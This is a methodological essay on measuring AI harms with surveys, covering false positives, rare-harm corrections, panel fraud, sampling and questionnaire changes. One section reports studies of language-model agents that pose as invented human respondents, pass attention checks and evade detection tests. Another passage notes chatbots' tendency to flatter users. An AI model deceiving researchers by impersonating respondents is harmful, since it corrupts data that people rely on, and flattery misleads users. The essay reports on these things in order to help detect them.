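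The crosswise model asks two questions at once, such as whether the respondent has evaded tax and whether her mother's birthday is in January or February. She says only whether her two answers are the same or different. Researchers know roughly what share of mothers have birthdays in those months, so they can estimate what share of respondents evaded tax.

Indirect survey questions can produce higher estimates than direct questions by wrongly counting people who have nothing to hide. For years, researchers judged indirect methods by whether they produced higher estimates, because they assumed that people hide embarrassing facts and that a higher figure must therefore be closer to the truth.

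To test whether people admit to cheating, Höglinger and Jann ran dice games in which 6,152 online participants could cheat to win $2. In one game, participants privately predicted a roll and then said whether they had been right. Only one in six should have won, so the researchers estimated from the number of claimed wins that about 25% had cheated. In the other game, participants won by rolling a six, and the computer recorded the roll. About 5% cheated. The researchers then asked participants whether they had been honest, using either a direct question or one of three indirect methods.

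In the prediction game, about a quarter of players cheated. The crosswise model gave the closest estimate, just over 15%, while the direct question and two forms of randomized response all gave less than 5%. But the crosswise model identified only 28% of the cheats, and about eight of its 15 percentage points came from wrongly counting 10.7% of the honest players as cheats. In the game with recorded rolls, it wrongly counted 11.9% of honest players and overestimated cheating by about eight points, while the direct question was accurate. Randomized response with forced answers gave a slightly negative estimate, which can happen only if some people don't follow the instructions. Höglinger and Jann concluded that no indirect method beat the direct question overall.

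Privacy did not always make people more honest. When asked directly, about 70% of people who had cheated admitted it if the computer had recorded their roll, compared with 10% if nobody could check. The two groups may have differed, since far fewer people cheated when they could be caught. Still, a method that protects respondents' privacy also protects those who lie.

Other tests have used questions to which almost everyone should answer no. Wolter and Diekmann (2020), in *False Positives and the "More-is-Better" Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, cite a list-experiment estimate that 12% of respondents had been invited to dinner by Singapore's prime minister, and a crosswise estimate that 8% of people had received a transplanted organ.

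Some evidence favours indirect methods. Höglinger and Jann cite a review of studies, mostly on paper or face to face, in which randomized response was more accurate than direct questions on average, though results varied widely. In *Nothing but the truth?*, Hoffmann, Meisters and Musch (2021) told some of 1,946 students to make themselves look good, which distorted their answers to a direct question about their behaviour on the road but did not affect the crosswise estimate. That is an advantage if people lie on purpose, but people who misunderstand the task could still produce false positives. The same team concluded in *More than random responding* (2022) that random answers do not explain away the crosswise model's results.

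False positives are a particular danger when measuring AI harms because most of these harms are rare. If 1% of people were victims of a sexual deepfake and the crosswise model wrongly counted 10.7% of everyone else as victims, the estimate would be above 10% even without the real victims. The error rate might be lower among people who aren't doing online surveys for pay, and admitting to cheating is different from admitting to being a victim. Even so, a private direct question is the safer choice for a main estimate. If survey designers also try an indirect method, they should include an impossible harm, such as fraud through a product that isn't yet on sale, to see how many people the method wrongly counts as victims.

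### Sexual deepfakes and scams

For sexual deepfakes, the San Jose results on rape are probably the closest guide, although they are more than 50 years old. They suggest that a survey would miss more cases when the offender is a classmate or former partner than when the offender is a stranger. The questions should appear on the respondent's own phone and describe the act ("Has anyone made or shared a fake sexual image of you?") without asking the respondent to describe the image. A parent shouldn't answer for a teenager, because the teenager may be hiding the incident from that parent.

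"Prefer not to say" should be a separate answer from "no". If 1.5% of people say yes and another 1% prefer not to say, researchers can report that between 1.5% and 2.5% are victims, assuming everyone else told the truth. Some people refuse any question about sex, so researchers should not treat all the refusals as yes.

Scam victims may fear looking foolish. A survey can make the admission easier by starting with what the offender did:

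> 1. Since 1 June, has anyone phoned you pretending to be a relative, a friend or someone from your bank?
> 2. Did you do anything they asked, even if you stopped partway?
> 3. Did any money leave your account, even if you got it back later?
> 4. Who have you told about this: family or friends, your bank, the police, someone else, or nobody?

Anyone can say yes to question 1 without embarrassment, and question 3 gives victims who avoided question 2 a second chance to disclose. Question 4 measures unreported harm, but only among people willing to mention the call at all. Researchers would need to test this wording against a plain question about losing money to fraud, because the extra steps could lead some people to stop answering.

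### Emotional reliance on chatbots

Two surveys led by RAND, a US research organisation, show how much young people keep to themselves about chatbots. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 in February and March 2025 and found that 13.1% had turned to generative AI for advice or help when sad, angry or nervous. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) put a slightly different question to 1,009 people in the same age range in November 2025, and 19.2% said yes.

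In the later survey, 63.3% of these users said they had told nobody about their use, while 28.0% had told a friend and 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. The sample included only 184 users, so the 63.3% has a margin of error of at least seven percentage points. Most of these young people disclosed their use in an online survey after telling nobody else, which is encouraging for self-completion. But participants under 18 needed the consent of an adult in their household, and some of these participants may have worried that a parent would see their answers. The survey can't measure how many people hid their use from everyone, including the researchers.

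Neither survey measured harm. In both, more than nine in ten users said the advice was somewhat or very helpful, although McBain and colleagues warn that these ratings could owe more to chatbots' tendency to flatter people than to the quality of their advice. Keeping chatbot use secret isn't a harm in itself, and privacy may be part of chatbots' appeal.

The share of young people who sought advice from AI rose from 13.1% to 19.2% between the two surveys, but the share who did so at least monthly barely changed, going from 8.6% to 8.2%. Among users, 65.5% sought advice at least monthly in the earlier survey, compared with 42.8% in the later one. The increase therefore came from people who rarely asked for advice and doesn't show growing reliance, although differences in wording and in the panels make the comparison rough.

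These surveys put a teenager who talks to a chatbot once and feels better in the same category of "user" as one who has stopped seeing her friends. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask whether respondents avoid people in order to talk to the chatbot, which a teenager may find harder to admit than using it.

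## Rare harms, samples and false reports

Victims who don't report a harm lower a survey's estimate. People who were not victims can raise it by answering yes, perhaps because they misread the question, misdated an event, clicked at random or were joking. The two kinds of error may roughly cancel if the harm is common. If it is rare, false reports can outnumber true ones, because nearly everyone in the sample is a non-victim who could make one.

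### How small errors swamp a rare harm

Suppose 1% of adults lost money to a caller with a cloned voice in the past year. A survey question about this has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 98%, so it misses three victims in ten and wrongly counts one non-victim in fifty:

measured prevalence = 0.70 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0268

The survey's estimate is 2.68%, nearly three times the true figure. Out of 10,000 respondents, 268 say yes, and 198 of those (about three quarters) are not victims. The survey's other results about victims therefore mostly describe people who were not victims. If half of the true victims among the 268 had gone to the police and none of the others said they had, the survey would show only 13% of victims going to the police.

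The same question would work quite well for a harm that affected 20% of adults. Of those surveyed, 15.6% would report the harm, and only a tenth of those reports would be false. At a prevalence of 1%, the specificity would have to be 99.7% for the number of false reports to equal the number of missed victims.

### Correcting the estimate

Analysts who know both error rates can work backwards to the true prevalence. With m for measured prevalence, p for true prevalence, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity:

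m = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

m = (1 − Sp) + p × (Se + Sp − 1)

p = (m + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

The last line is the Rogan-Gladen correction, named after the two researchers who published it in 1978. In the example it gives 0.0068 ÷ 0.68, or exactly 1%. But it works so well only because the example supplies the exact error rates. The table shows what happens to the same measured 2.68% if analysts assume a slightly different specificity:

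| Assumed specificity | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 97% | −0.48% |
| 97.5% | 0.27% |
| 98% | 1.00% |
| 98.5% | 1.72% |
| 99% | 2.43% |

A negative prevalence is impossible, so analysts who got one would know their assumed specificity was too low, but not what the right value was. Sensitivity matters much less. Raising it from 50% to 90%, with specificity at 98%, lowers the corrected figure only from 1.42% to 0.77%.

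Nobody knows the specificity of a question about AI harm to within a percentage point. Estimating a false-positive rate of 2% to within half a point would take about 3,000 people known not to be victims. Even with that precision, the estimated prevalence of harm could range from 0.27% to 1.72%.

Changes in prevalence are easier to correct than levels. If the true prevalence doubled to 2%, the measured prevalence would rise by 0.68 of a percentage point, to 3.36%. Dividing that rise by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is also 0.68 here, gives the true rise of one point. Assuming a specificity of 97% or 99% would hardly change the result. This correction works only if the error rates stay the same between surveys.

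Preventing false reports is usually better than subtracting them afterwards. Suppose a detailed incident report rules out 90% of the 198 false reports and wrongly rejects 5% of the 70 true ones. About 86 reports remain, fewer than a quarter of them false, and the estimate is 0.86%.

### The dispute over defensive gun use

Criminologists have argued for three decades about whether false reports explain a high survey estimate of defensive gun use. Kleck and Gertz (1995), in *Armed Resistance to Crime*, estimated that American civilians used guns to defend themselves against other people 2.2 to 2.5 million times a year. The National Academies' *The Use of Firearms to Defend Against Criminals*, an expert committee's review of the dispute, puts their estimate at 2,549,862, nearly 22 times the NCVS estimate of 116,398.

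Kleck and Gertz's interviewers telephoned 4,977 randomly chosen adults in early 1993 and did not ask for their names. They asked whether anyone in the household had used a gun for protection in the past five years, even without firing it, and then whether this had happened in the past 12 months. A case counted only if the person had confronted someone, named a specific crime that seemed to be under way, and at least threatened the other person with the gun. Uses by police officers, soldiers and security guards did not count. Supervisors phoned back everyone who reported a case.

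Kleck and Gertz thought the NCVS detected only a very small share of defensive gun uses. Its interviewers work for the federal government, know where respondents live, and never ask directly about defending oneself with a gun. They ask only whether victims did anything to protect themselves, and only after the victim has mentioned a crime. In 1992, victims said 88% of violent crimes happened away from home, where having a gun was often illegal, so mentioning the gun could mean confessing to a crime.

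The public health researcher David Hemenway replied in 1997 that the telephone survey's estimate was far too high, and that the rarity of defensive gun use could explain why. If 1% of 1,000 people have used a gun defensively, 990 people can make a false report and only ten can conceal a true one. Kleck and Gertz's annual estimate rested on reports from about 1.33% of adults, equivalent to 66 of their respondents. If the NCVS figure were right, only about three of those 66 reports would have been genuine. The rest would require false reports from just 1.3% of the respondents who had not used a gun defensively.

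Hemenway suggested that some respondents had misdated older events to the past year and that others wanted to look heroic. He pointed out that people also tell pollsters they have had contact with alien spacecraft. Comparing the survey with other data, he found that its results implied that people used guns defensively in every burglary of an occupied home. The results also implied that gun users believed they had wounded or killed 207,000 offenders a year, although emergency rooms treated only about 100,000 people for non-fatal gunshot injuries.

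Kleck and Gertz (1997), in *The Illegitimacy of One-Sided Speculation*, answered that Hemenway had shown only that false reports could outnumber concealed ones, not that they did. They argued that a respondent could hide a gun use by saying "no", whereas a false report required as many as 19 consistent answers. Few of the stories were heroic, and only 3% involved an exchange of shots. They added that the comparisons with burglaries and hospital records relied on small subgroups, and that a burglar with a minor wound would avoid a hospital that had to report it to the police.

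They offered a rival set of assumptions for 5,000 people: 48 true reports, 48 concealed uses and ten false reports. The true prevalence would then be 1.92%, well above the measured one. (Their counts give a measured prevalence of 1.16%, not the 1.32% they state, but the argument survives the slip.)

Their main evidence for these assumptions came from drug tests, and it is weaker than it looks. In one study, 61 of 85 people whose hair tested positive for cocaine had denied using it, while none of the 29 who tested negative had claimed to use it. This is good evidence that people conceal illegal acts, but a study of 29 people can't distinguish a false-positive rate of zero from the 1.3% that would be enough for Hemenway's argument. In another study, 16 of 86 people falsely denied using cocaine and one reported use that the test did not confirm. Kleck and Gertz concluded that false positives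 hardly exist. But at most 70 of the 86 can have been non-users, so one false report among them is a rate of at least 1.4%. A single case proves little either way, and people may have different reasons for misreporting cocaine use and self-defence.

Kleck and Gertz also cited another national survey that estimated 2.45 million. Such agreement rules out chance, but similar telephone surveys could share the same false-positive rate. *Defensive Gun Uses*, an analysis of a national telephone survey, concludes that a small proportion of false reports could produce a large overestimate even if every genuine user concealed the event.

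Part of the gap comes from what the surveys ask. The National Academies committee describes an experiment in which David McDowall and colleagues put both sets of questions to 3,006 people in random order. The NCVS questions produced a third as many reports as the other set. The sample contained too many gun owners to represent the country, but even if that ratio held generally, a factof about seven would remain unexplained. The surveys' response rates also differed. Kleck and Gertz's was somewhere between 14% and 61%, compared with about 95% for the NCVS at the time. The committee found no factual basis for either side's assumptions about reporting errors.

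The number of defensive gun uses is still disputed. Kleck maintained in a 2015 *Politico Magazine* article that he and Gertz had refuted all of Hemenway's claims. NRA-ILA (2015), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, reposted the article. Everytown (2025), which campaigns for gun control, estimates about 69,000 defensive uses a year. A Rutgers University team surveyed 8,009 adults in May 2024, according to Rutgers Health's *Defensive Firearm Use Is Far Less Common Than Exposure to Gun Violence*. Of the 3,000 with access to a gun, 91.7% had never used one defensively and under 1% had done so in the past year, according to WHYY's *Gun owners rarely use firearms for self-defense, Rutgers report shows*. These low percentages do not necessarily support the lower estimate. If a third of American adults have access to a gun, a little under 1% of them is still more than 800,000 people,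 and a few false reports would matter as much here as they did in 1993.

Designers of AI harm surveys can ask everyone about a harm directly, or ask only people who have already mentioned a concrete event, such as money leaving their account. Asking only the smaller group produces fewer false reports, because fewer non-victims get the question, but it misses victims who conceal the event or never noticed it.

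### Careless, joking and fraudulent answers

Kleck and Gertz's respondents were randomly chosen people answering an unexpected call. Opt-in panels have an additional problem, because their members sign themselves up, usually for small rewards, and some want to finish as quickly as possible. Others answer as a joke. Undark calls these respondents "survey trolls" in *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024).

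In a December 2023 opt-in poll by *The Economist* and YouGov, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that "the Holocaust is a myth". The Pew Research Center put the same question to 5,140 adults in January 2024, using a panel it recruits by post from randomly chosen addresses. Pew's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* reports that 3% of people under 30 agreed, the same share as in every other age group. In the opt-in poll, 48% of young adults favoured making abortion illegal always or except in special circumstances, compared with 23% in Pew's.

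In an earlier experiment, in February 2022, Pew researchers asked people in an opt-in sample whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Hardly any Americans are, but 12% of respondents under 30 said yes, as did 24% of those who identified as Hispanic. The researchers suspect that some people give a false age or ethnicity to qualify for paid surveys. Many of these respondents seem to say yes to almost anything. When Pew researchers asked 16 yes-or-no questions on subjects from smoking to workers' compensation, young and Hispanic members of opt-in samples were especially likely to say yes to ten or more. Very few members of probability panels did.

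The submarine question in effect measures specificity, which was about 88% for respondents under 30. A question about AI harm with that specificity, a sensitivity of 70% and a true prevalence of 1% would produce an estimate of 12.6%, and 94% of the reports would be false. These false reports would also make young people look far more at risk than their parents. Readers would easily believe this, because young people use AI more.

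If 3% of a sample carelessly click at random on a yes-or-no question, they add about 1.5 percentage points to the estimated rate of a harm, which is more than the true rate if the harm affects 1% of people. Survey designers can include an impossible claim, like the submarine licence, and exclude anyone who makes it. Excluding people merely because they report many harms is riskier, since some people really do suffer many.

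### Language models that answer surveys

These checks rely on fraudulent respondents being careless, and a language model need not be. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, describes a program built at Dartmouth College that used an OpenAI model to complete whole surveys as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. It also kept its answers consistent. For example, as an 88-year-old, it reported having grown-up children and spending no time at their sports matches. When told that humans should type 17 and language models should type the first digits of pi, it always typed 17.

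Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) reports that between 10 and 52 fake responses, at five cents each, would have changed the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 US election. Those races were close, but a survey of a rare harm is just as easy to distort. If ten of 1,000 respondents are true victims, adding ten fake victims roughly doubles the estimate. Halving it would take 1,000 fake non-victims, so exaggerating a rare harm takes far fewer fake responses than understating it.

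Westwood showed that such a program could work but did not measure how many were already answering surveys. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey from a link is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a panel that tracks its members over time. Their distinction is sound, though one of them works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it.

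Two later studies tried to measure the problem. One, which Prolific funded, flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies but about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. The study's lead author thought the flagged answers were too poor to come from modern chatbots and probably came from older, cruder bots. Westwood objected that outsiders could not verify the results because Prolific had not released its detection tool.

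The other study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), has a more useful comparison group. To measure how often real humans failed its detection tests, 211 people first took them in person. Of these people, 2.4% failed at least one of the five best tests, while every commercial AI agent working from simple instructions failed at least one. Across seven platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6.0% on Prolific to 41.0% on Mechanical Turk. After the Rogan-Gladen correction, the estimated share of AI respondents is about 4% on Prolific and 40% on Mechanical Turk. The Prolific estimate is not clearly different from zero, and all seven samples were small (76 to 205 respondents). Some of the failures may also have come from humans who pasted in text.

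One agent, whose designer knew all the tests, escaped detection every time. Running it cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1. That loss should deter someone who wants the payment, but not a company or campaign group that wants to change the result.

Panels have tightened their checks. CloudResearch says it requires members of its Connect panel to show government identification and match it with a selfie, and that it monitors how they type and move the mouse. Verasight says it verifies phone numbers and compares members' details with public records. Even so, 10.8% of Connect's respondents and 8.6% of Verasight's failed Zhang and colleagues' tests. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

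Identity checks can't stop a real panel member from asking a chatbot to write an answer. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question, though some of them may not have been using a chatbot. Chatbot-written answers could spoil an incident report, which relies on victims' own accounts to weed out false cases.

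Random recruitment offers better protection because fraudsters can't volunteer. The Pew Research Center says that AI-faked responses threaten opt-in surveys but not its own panel. *Public opinion trends in American society* says the risk almost disappears in face-to-face interviews.

Incident databases contain doubtful cases too. The OECD entry *AI-Generated Survey Responses Undermine Public Opinion Polls in the US* classifies Westwood's demonstration as an incident in which harm occurred, although it showed only what such a program could do to a poll.

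### Ten cases in a thousand

If 1% of people have suffered a harm, a survey of 1,000 people will find only about ten victims, even if every answer is true. Sampling error alone gives the estimate a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. If the next year's survey found 20 victims, the apparent doubling would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Many surveys about AI are smaller than that. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers with public surveys on AI and found a median sample of 607. A sample of that size would include about six victims of a harm that affects 1% of people, and more likely than not would include no victims of a harm that affects one person in 1,000.

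The table shows how many people a survey needs for a margin of error of one fifth of the estimate, such as 0.8% to 1.2% for an estimate of 1%. The figures are for a simple random sample in which every answer is correct.

| True prevalence | Expected victims among 1,000 people | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | about 900 |
| 1% | 10 | about 9,500 |
| 0.1% | 1 | about 96,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | about 960,000 |

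Adding questions to an existing large survey is a cheaper way to get a large sample. In 2023 the NCVS interviewed 226,480 people, enough to include about 200 victims of a harm that affects one person in 1,000. But a larger sample does not correct for false reports. With 100,000 respondents, the survey in the cloned-voice example would still produce the wrong estimate of 2.68%, with a margin of error of only 0.1 percentage points.

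Researchers can also oversample people who are more likely to have suffered the harm, then give each of them less weight. Kleck and Gertz did this with men and people in the South and West, where more people own guns. The Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2023) describes oversampling Hispanic men, non-Hispanic Black men and Asian adults to get more precise estimates about those groups.

Oversampling heavy chatbot users can find many more victims while barely improving the national estimate of harm. Suppose heavy users make up 10% of adults, and that a chatbot has harmed 5.5% of them and 0.5% of everyone else, or 1% of adults overall. An ordinary sample of 1,000 would include about 100 heavy users and ten victims. A sample of the same size with 500 heavy users would include about 30 victims. That would be much better for studying harm among heavy users, but the standard error of the national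 estimate would fall only from 0.31 to 0.30 of a percentage point. Each of the few victims among the other 500 people would carry more weight, so chance variation in their number would affect the estimate more.

Imagining the Digital Future (2025), a US research centre, surveyed 500 adults, all of whom had used language models. A sample like this can describe what users do, but it leaves out harm to people who have never used AI.

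Pooling several years of surveys is simpler. Three annual surveys of 1,000 people would together include about 30 victims of a 1% harm and cut the margin of error by about 40% compared with a single survey. But the result is an average over the three years. If the prevalence rose from 0.5% to 1% and then 2%, the pooled estimate would be about 1.2%, and it would be available only after the harm had quadrupled. Pooling therefore suits stable harms better than harms from a new product.

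### People who are never interviewed

A larger sample will not reach people whom a survey excludes, and a survey of AI harm would have much the same gaps as the NCVS. It would miss a man in a psychiatric hospital after months of delusional conversations with a chatbot, and someone kept in jail partly because of a risk-scoring program. Many surveys also leave out teenagers or reach them only through a parent.

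Online surveys can miss people without internet access, who may never have used a chatbot but can still lose a benefit because of an automated decision. Pew gives such people a tablet and an internet connection if they join its panel, and the UK survey of attitudes to AI interviewed some people by telephone. Surveys run on opt-in websites do neither, and both cost money.

Other people are eligible but don't take part. Lohr, in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*, notes that the NCVS response rate fell from close to 90% in 1993 to about 49% in 2024. In 2024 it was only about 40% among people aged 18 to 24, the group that usually has the highest rate of victimization. The National Academies committee gives an example in which 500 of 1,000 people respond and five of them report an event. From the answers alone, the prevalence among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 0.5%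 to 50.5%. The extremes are implausible, but if nonrespondents had just twice the rate of respondents, the true figure would be 1.5% instead of 1%.

Researchers could ask relatives about people who have died or are in hospital, but Kleck and Gertz's survey suggests that this method may miss cases. Respondents could report gun use by anyone in their household, yet 85% of the reports were about themselves. Kleck and Gertz thought that respondents were unwilling to inform on relatives or did not know what their relatives had done. The same pattern could arise if some respondents invented stories about themselves. A parent may likewise not know what a son discussed with a chatbot before he killed himself. If several relatives each report his death, the survey may count it more than once.

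The most serious AI harms are therefore the hardest for a survey to measure. Suppose chatbots' advice put 5,000 Americans in hospital every year. A sample as large as that of the 2023 NCVS would include only about four of them, assuming that all had gone home and agreed to an interview. If one person in 1,000 wrongly reported such a hospital stay, the survey would also record more than 200 false cases. Deaths would not appear at all. Statisticians count homicides using death certificates and police records, which miss very few cases. A death certificate can identify a suicide or an overdose, but it has no field for recording a chatbot's involvement.

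## Keeping the measure stable while definitions change

A single survey measures the level of harm, but most people who pay for surveys also want to know the trend, such as whether AI harm is growing or whether a new rule reduced it. Four kinds of definitional drift can change the measured trend while the harm itself stays the same: designers rewrite the questionnaire, a law or statistics office changes an official category, the public comes to see more or fewer experiences as harmful, or people change their minds about what counts as AI. Analysts can prepare for a new questionnaire or law because they know its date, but public understanding changes without a set date, so a survey has to measure that change as it happens.

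### A new questionnaire

The National Crime Victimization Survey has replaced its whole questionnaire twice. The 1992 version added more prompts and a direct question about sexual attacks. It also raised the minimum number of similar incidents that interviewers could record as a series from three to six. Annual estimates excluded series at the time, so this change alone added incidents to the count. For 18 months, half the sample answered the old questionnaire and half answered the new one. Kindermann, Lynch and Cantor (1997) compared the two halves in *Effects of the Redesign on Victimization Estimates*.

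The latest redesign grew out of advice from the National Research Council in 2008 and 2009, according to *The Future of the NCVS*. In 2024 the Census Bureau again split the sample at random by address. The Bureau of Justice Statistics released the first estimates from the new questionnaire on 9 October 2026 (Newsroom America, *Justice Department Releases First Victimization Estimates From Redesigned National Crime Victimization Survey*, 2026). The table shows them beside the 1992 results. The 2024 rates are per 1,000 people for violent crimes and per 1,000 households for the rest.

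| Crime | Rise due to the 1992 redesign | Old questionnaire, 2024 | New questionnaire, 2024 | New ÷ old, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rape (with sexual assault in 2024) | 157% | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Robbery | no clear change | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Aggravated assault | 24% | 4.7 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Simple assault | 75% | 14.4 | 18.8 | 1.3 |
| Burglary (with trespassing in 2024) | 20% | 12.0 | 14.0 | 1.2 |
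| Motor vehicle theft | no clear change | 6.3 | 8.9 | 1.4 |
| Other household theft | 27% | 79.3 | 104.6 | 1.3 |

The crime analyst Jeff Asher notes that the gap in 2024 was generally larger for crimes that victims often keep from the police (Asher (2026), in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*). Rape fits that pattern, and so does robbery, which victims usually report and which had a smaller gap. Motor vehicle theft doesn't fit, because victims report three quarters of these thefts, yet the new questionnaire found about 40% more of them. Better prompts for embarrassing or half-forgotten crimes can't easily explain that increase.

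### From an overlap to a conversion factor

Because chance decided which households received which questionnaire, the two halves should have suffered about the same amount of crime. Any gap beyond sampling error therefore comes from the questionnaires. Dividing one rate by the other gives a conversion factor, here for all violent crime:

28.7 ÷ 23.3 = 1.23

The old questionnaire gave a violence rate of 22.5 in 2023, and the new one gave 25.7 in 2025. Converting the 2025 rate to the old scale gives 25.7 ÷ 1.23 = 20.9, which is 7% below the 2023 rate. Comparing the two rates without converting them would show a 14% rise, because the questionnaire changed.

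The factor of 1.23 comes from simple arithmetic on published rates and is not an official figure. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *NCVS Redesign 2025 Supporting Statement A* (2024) said the overlap should show whether the historical trend needed a statistical adjustment. Truman and Tapp warn only that estimates from the two questionnaires are not comparable.

A single conversion factor can also go out of date when the mix of harms changes. Suppose that in the overlap year the old AI questionnaire finds 10 deepfakes and 30 scams per 1,000 people, and the new one finds 20 and 30. The factor is then 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25. If deepfakes triple over the next few years, the new version will find 60 deepfakes and 30 scams. Dividing the total of 90 by 1.25 gives 72, but the old version would have found only 60. Analysts should therefore convert each harm separately and add up the results, although each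 separate factor rests on fewer cases.

### What halving the sample cost

Halving a sample multiplies the standard error of an estimate by √2, or about 1.41. The difference between the two halves has twice the standard error of the full-sample estimate, because each half's estimate contains error.

For violent crime in 2024, the 95% confidence interval was 20.3 to 26.3 with the old questionnaire and about 25.0 to 32.4 with the new one. Treating the two halves of the sample as independent gives a plausible range of 1.03 to 1.48 for the true conversion factor. The 2025 rate could then be anywhere from 17 to 25 on the old scale, even before allowing for its own sampling error. The overlap data suggest that the new questionnaire records more violence, but they are too imprecise to show whether violence rose or fell between 2023 and 2025.

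The smaller sample also made the ordinary results for 2024 less reliable, including the large swings in police reporting rates. Lohr judged that the small sample and low response rate made it hard to draw any conclusions about trends.

The bureau considered temporarily enlarging the sample but decided against it. Truman and Brotsos (2023) explain in *Update on the NCVS Instrument Redesign* that new households would have meant many more first interviews, in which telescoping inflates the number of incidents reported. The Census Bureau would also have needed new interviewers, who tend to record more incidents than experienced ones do. A larger sample would have reduced random error but might have introduced bias.

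The same interviewers used both questionnaires, so an interviewer trained to probe more patiently with the new version might start doing so with the old one. That would raise the old rate and make the conversion factor too low. The bureau planned to watch for this by tracking how interviews went. It suspended all the survey's supplements in 2023 and 2024, including those on fraud and identity theft, just as voice cloning was becoming cheap.

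The effects continued into 2025. The Justice Department called that year's 25% fall in violent victimization the largest since 1973, according to CBS News' *Violent crime victimization fell 25% in 2025 over prior year* (2026). That figure excludes simple assault; with it included, the rate fell by about 10%, which was not statistically significant. Both years used the new questionnaire, so the comparison needs no conversion. But the 2024 figure came from half a sample, and the survey lost its October and November interviews in 2025 because of a government shutdown. A rough calculation from the published standard errors puts the true fall between 5% and 41%, and estimates this noisy produce record changes more often than precise ones do.

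### A change in the official category

A total can jump when officials change what it includes, even if every question stays the same. The new American questionnaire gave a property crime rate of 138.0 per 1,000 households in 2024, 41% higher than the 97.6 from the old one. Part of that difference comes from vandalism, which only the new total includes, at 10.4 per 1,000. Without vandalism, the new rate is 31% higher.

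The Crime Survey for England and Wales had a much larger jump. For decades its main total covered violence, theft, burglary and criminal damage, but not fraud or computer misuse (such as hacking and viruses), although both were already illegal. In October 2015 the survey added questions about them for half its sample. For the year to September 2016, the Office for National Statistics estimated 6.2 million crimes on the old definition and 11.8 million on the new one, which added 3.6 million frauds and 2.0 million cases of computer misuse.

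The office published both totals, which avoided the false impression that crime had nearly doubled. Readers can still follow the old series back to 1981, but nobody can recover the earlier history of fraud. The old total had fallen steeply since the mid-1990s, and some offenders may have moved from burglary to online fraud over that period. The survey has no fraud estimates from those years that could show how many did.

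Surveys of AI harms face the same risk, since legislators are still deciding which of those harms are crimes. In May 2025 the US Take It Down Act made it a federal crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. If a survey asked whether anyone had "illegally" shared such an image, its estimate could have risen that year even if no more images were shared. A question that asked only whether someone had shared a fake sexual image would have kept its meaning. Analysts could then apply the law's definition to the answers, including those from earlier years.

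### A wider idea of harm

The psychologist Nick Haslam argued in *Concept Creep* (2016) that psychology's concepts of harm have expanded outwards to new kinds of case and downwards to milder ones. Early researchers, for example, defined bullying as repeated, deliberate aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. Later definitions expanded outwards to include adults at work and messages online. Some also expanded downwards by dropping the requirement that the behaviour be repeated or deliberate. Haslam made similar arguments about abuse, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice.

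Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 teenage girls have had a classmate make a fake nude image of them, and that the rate is the same five years later. Half of these girls call it abuse in the first year, and three quarters do in the later one. A survey that asked about "abuse" would show a 50% rise, from 20 to 30 per 1,000, even though the classmates' behavior hadn't changed.

Critics of Haslam object that a wider concept may be a better one. For example, a society that starts to call rape within marriage rape has corrected a mistake. Haslam accepts that expansion can do good as well as harm. The dispute matters little to a survey, because even a justified change in meaning prevents direct comparison of answers from different years. A more serious limitation is that Haslam chose six concepts and traced them mainly through the writings of psychologists, who may use words differently from survey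 respondents. The pattern also has exceptions. When Haslam and colleagues later examined large collections of text, they expected the words appearing near "anxiety" and "depression" to have become less severe over the decades, but found that they had become more severe.

Levari and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, tested whether people widen a category when examples of it become rare. They showed participants 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some participants, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout, while for others that share fell to 6% after the first 200 dots. As blue dots became scarce, the second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when the researchers warned participants about the change or paid them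 to be consistent. The result was similar when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical.

The experiments don't show that people will always find a steady amount of harm, however little remains. They lasted a single session, the shift occurred mainly in borderline cases, and few people judge hundreds of harms in a row. The explanation is also disputed. Levari (2022) argued, in *Range-frequency effects can explain and eliminate prevalence-induced concept change*, that people judge each item by its place among those they have recently seen. If so, the shift depends on the whole mixture of cases, and rarity alone need not widen a category.

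For AI, the experiments also suggest the opposite of Haslam's account. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, people narrowed the category. If AI scams multiply, respondents may stop thinking the minor ones worth mentioning, and a survey would understate the growth. But if Haslam is right about harm in general, respondents may mention more of the minor ones. Nobody can tell in advance which effect will be stronger, so correcting for drift by assumption could easily make the estimated trend less accurate.

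### A changing idea of AI

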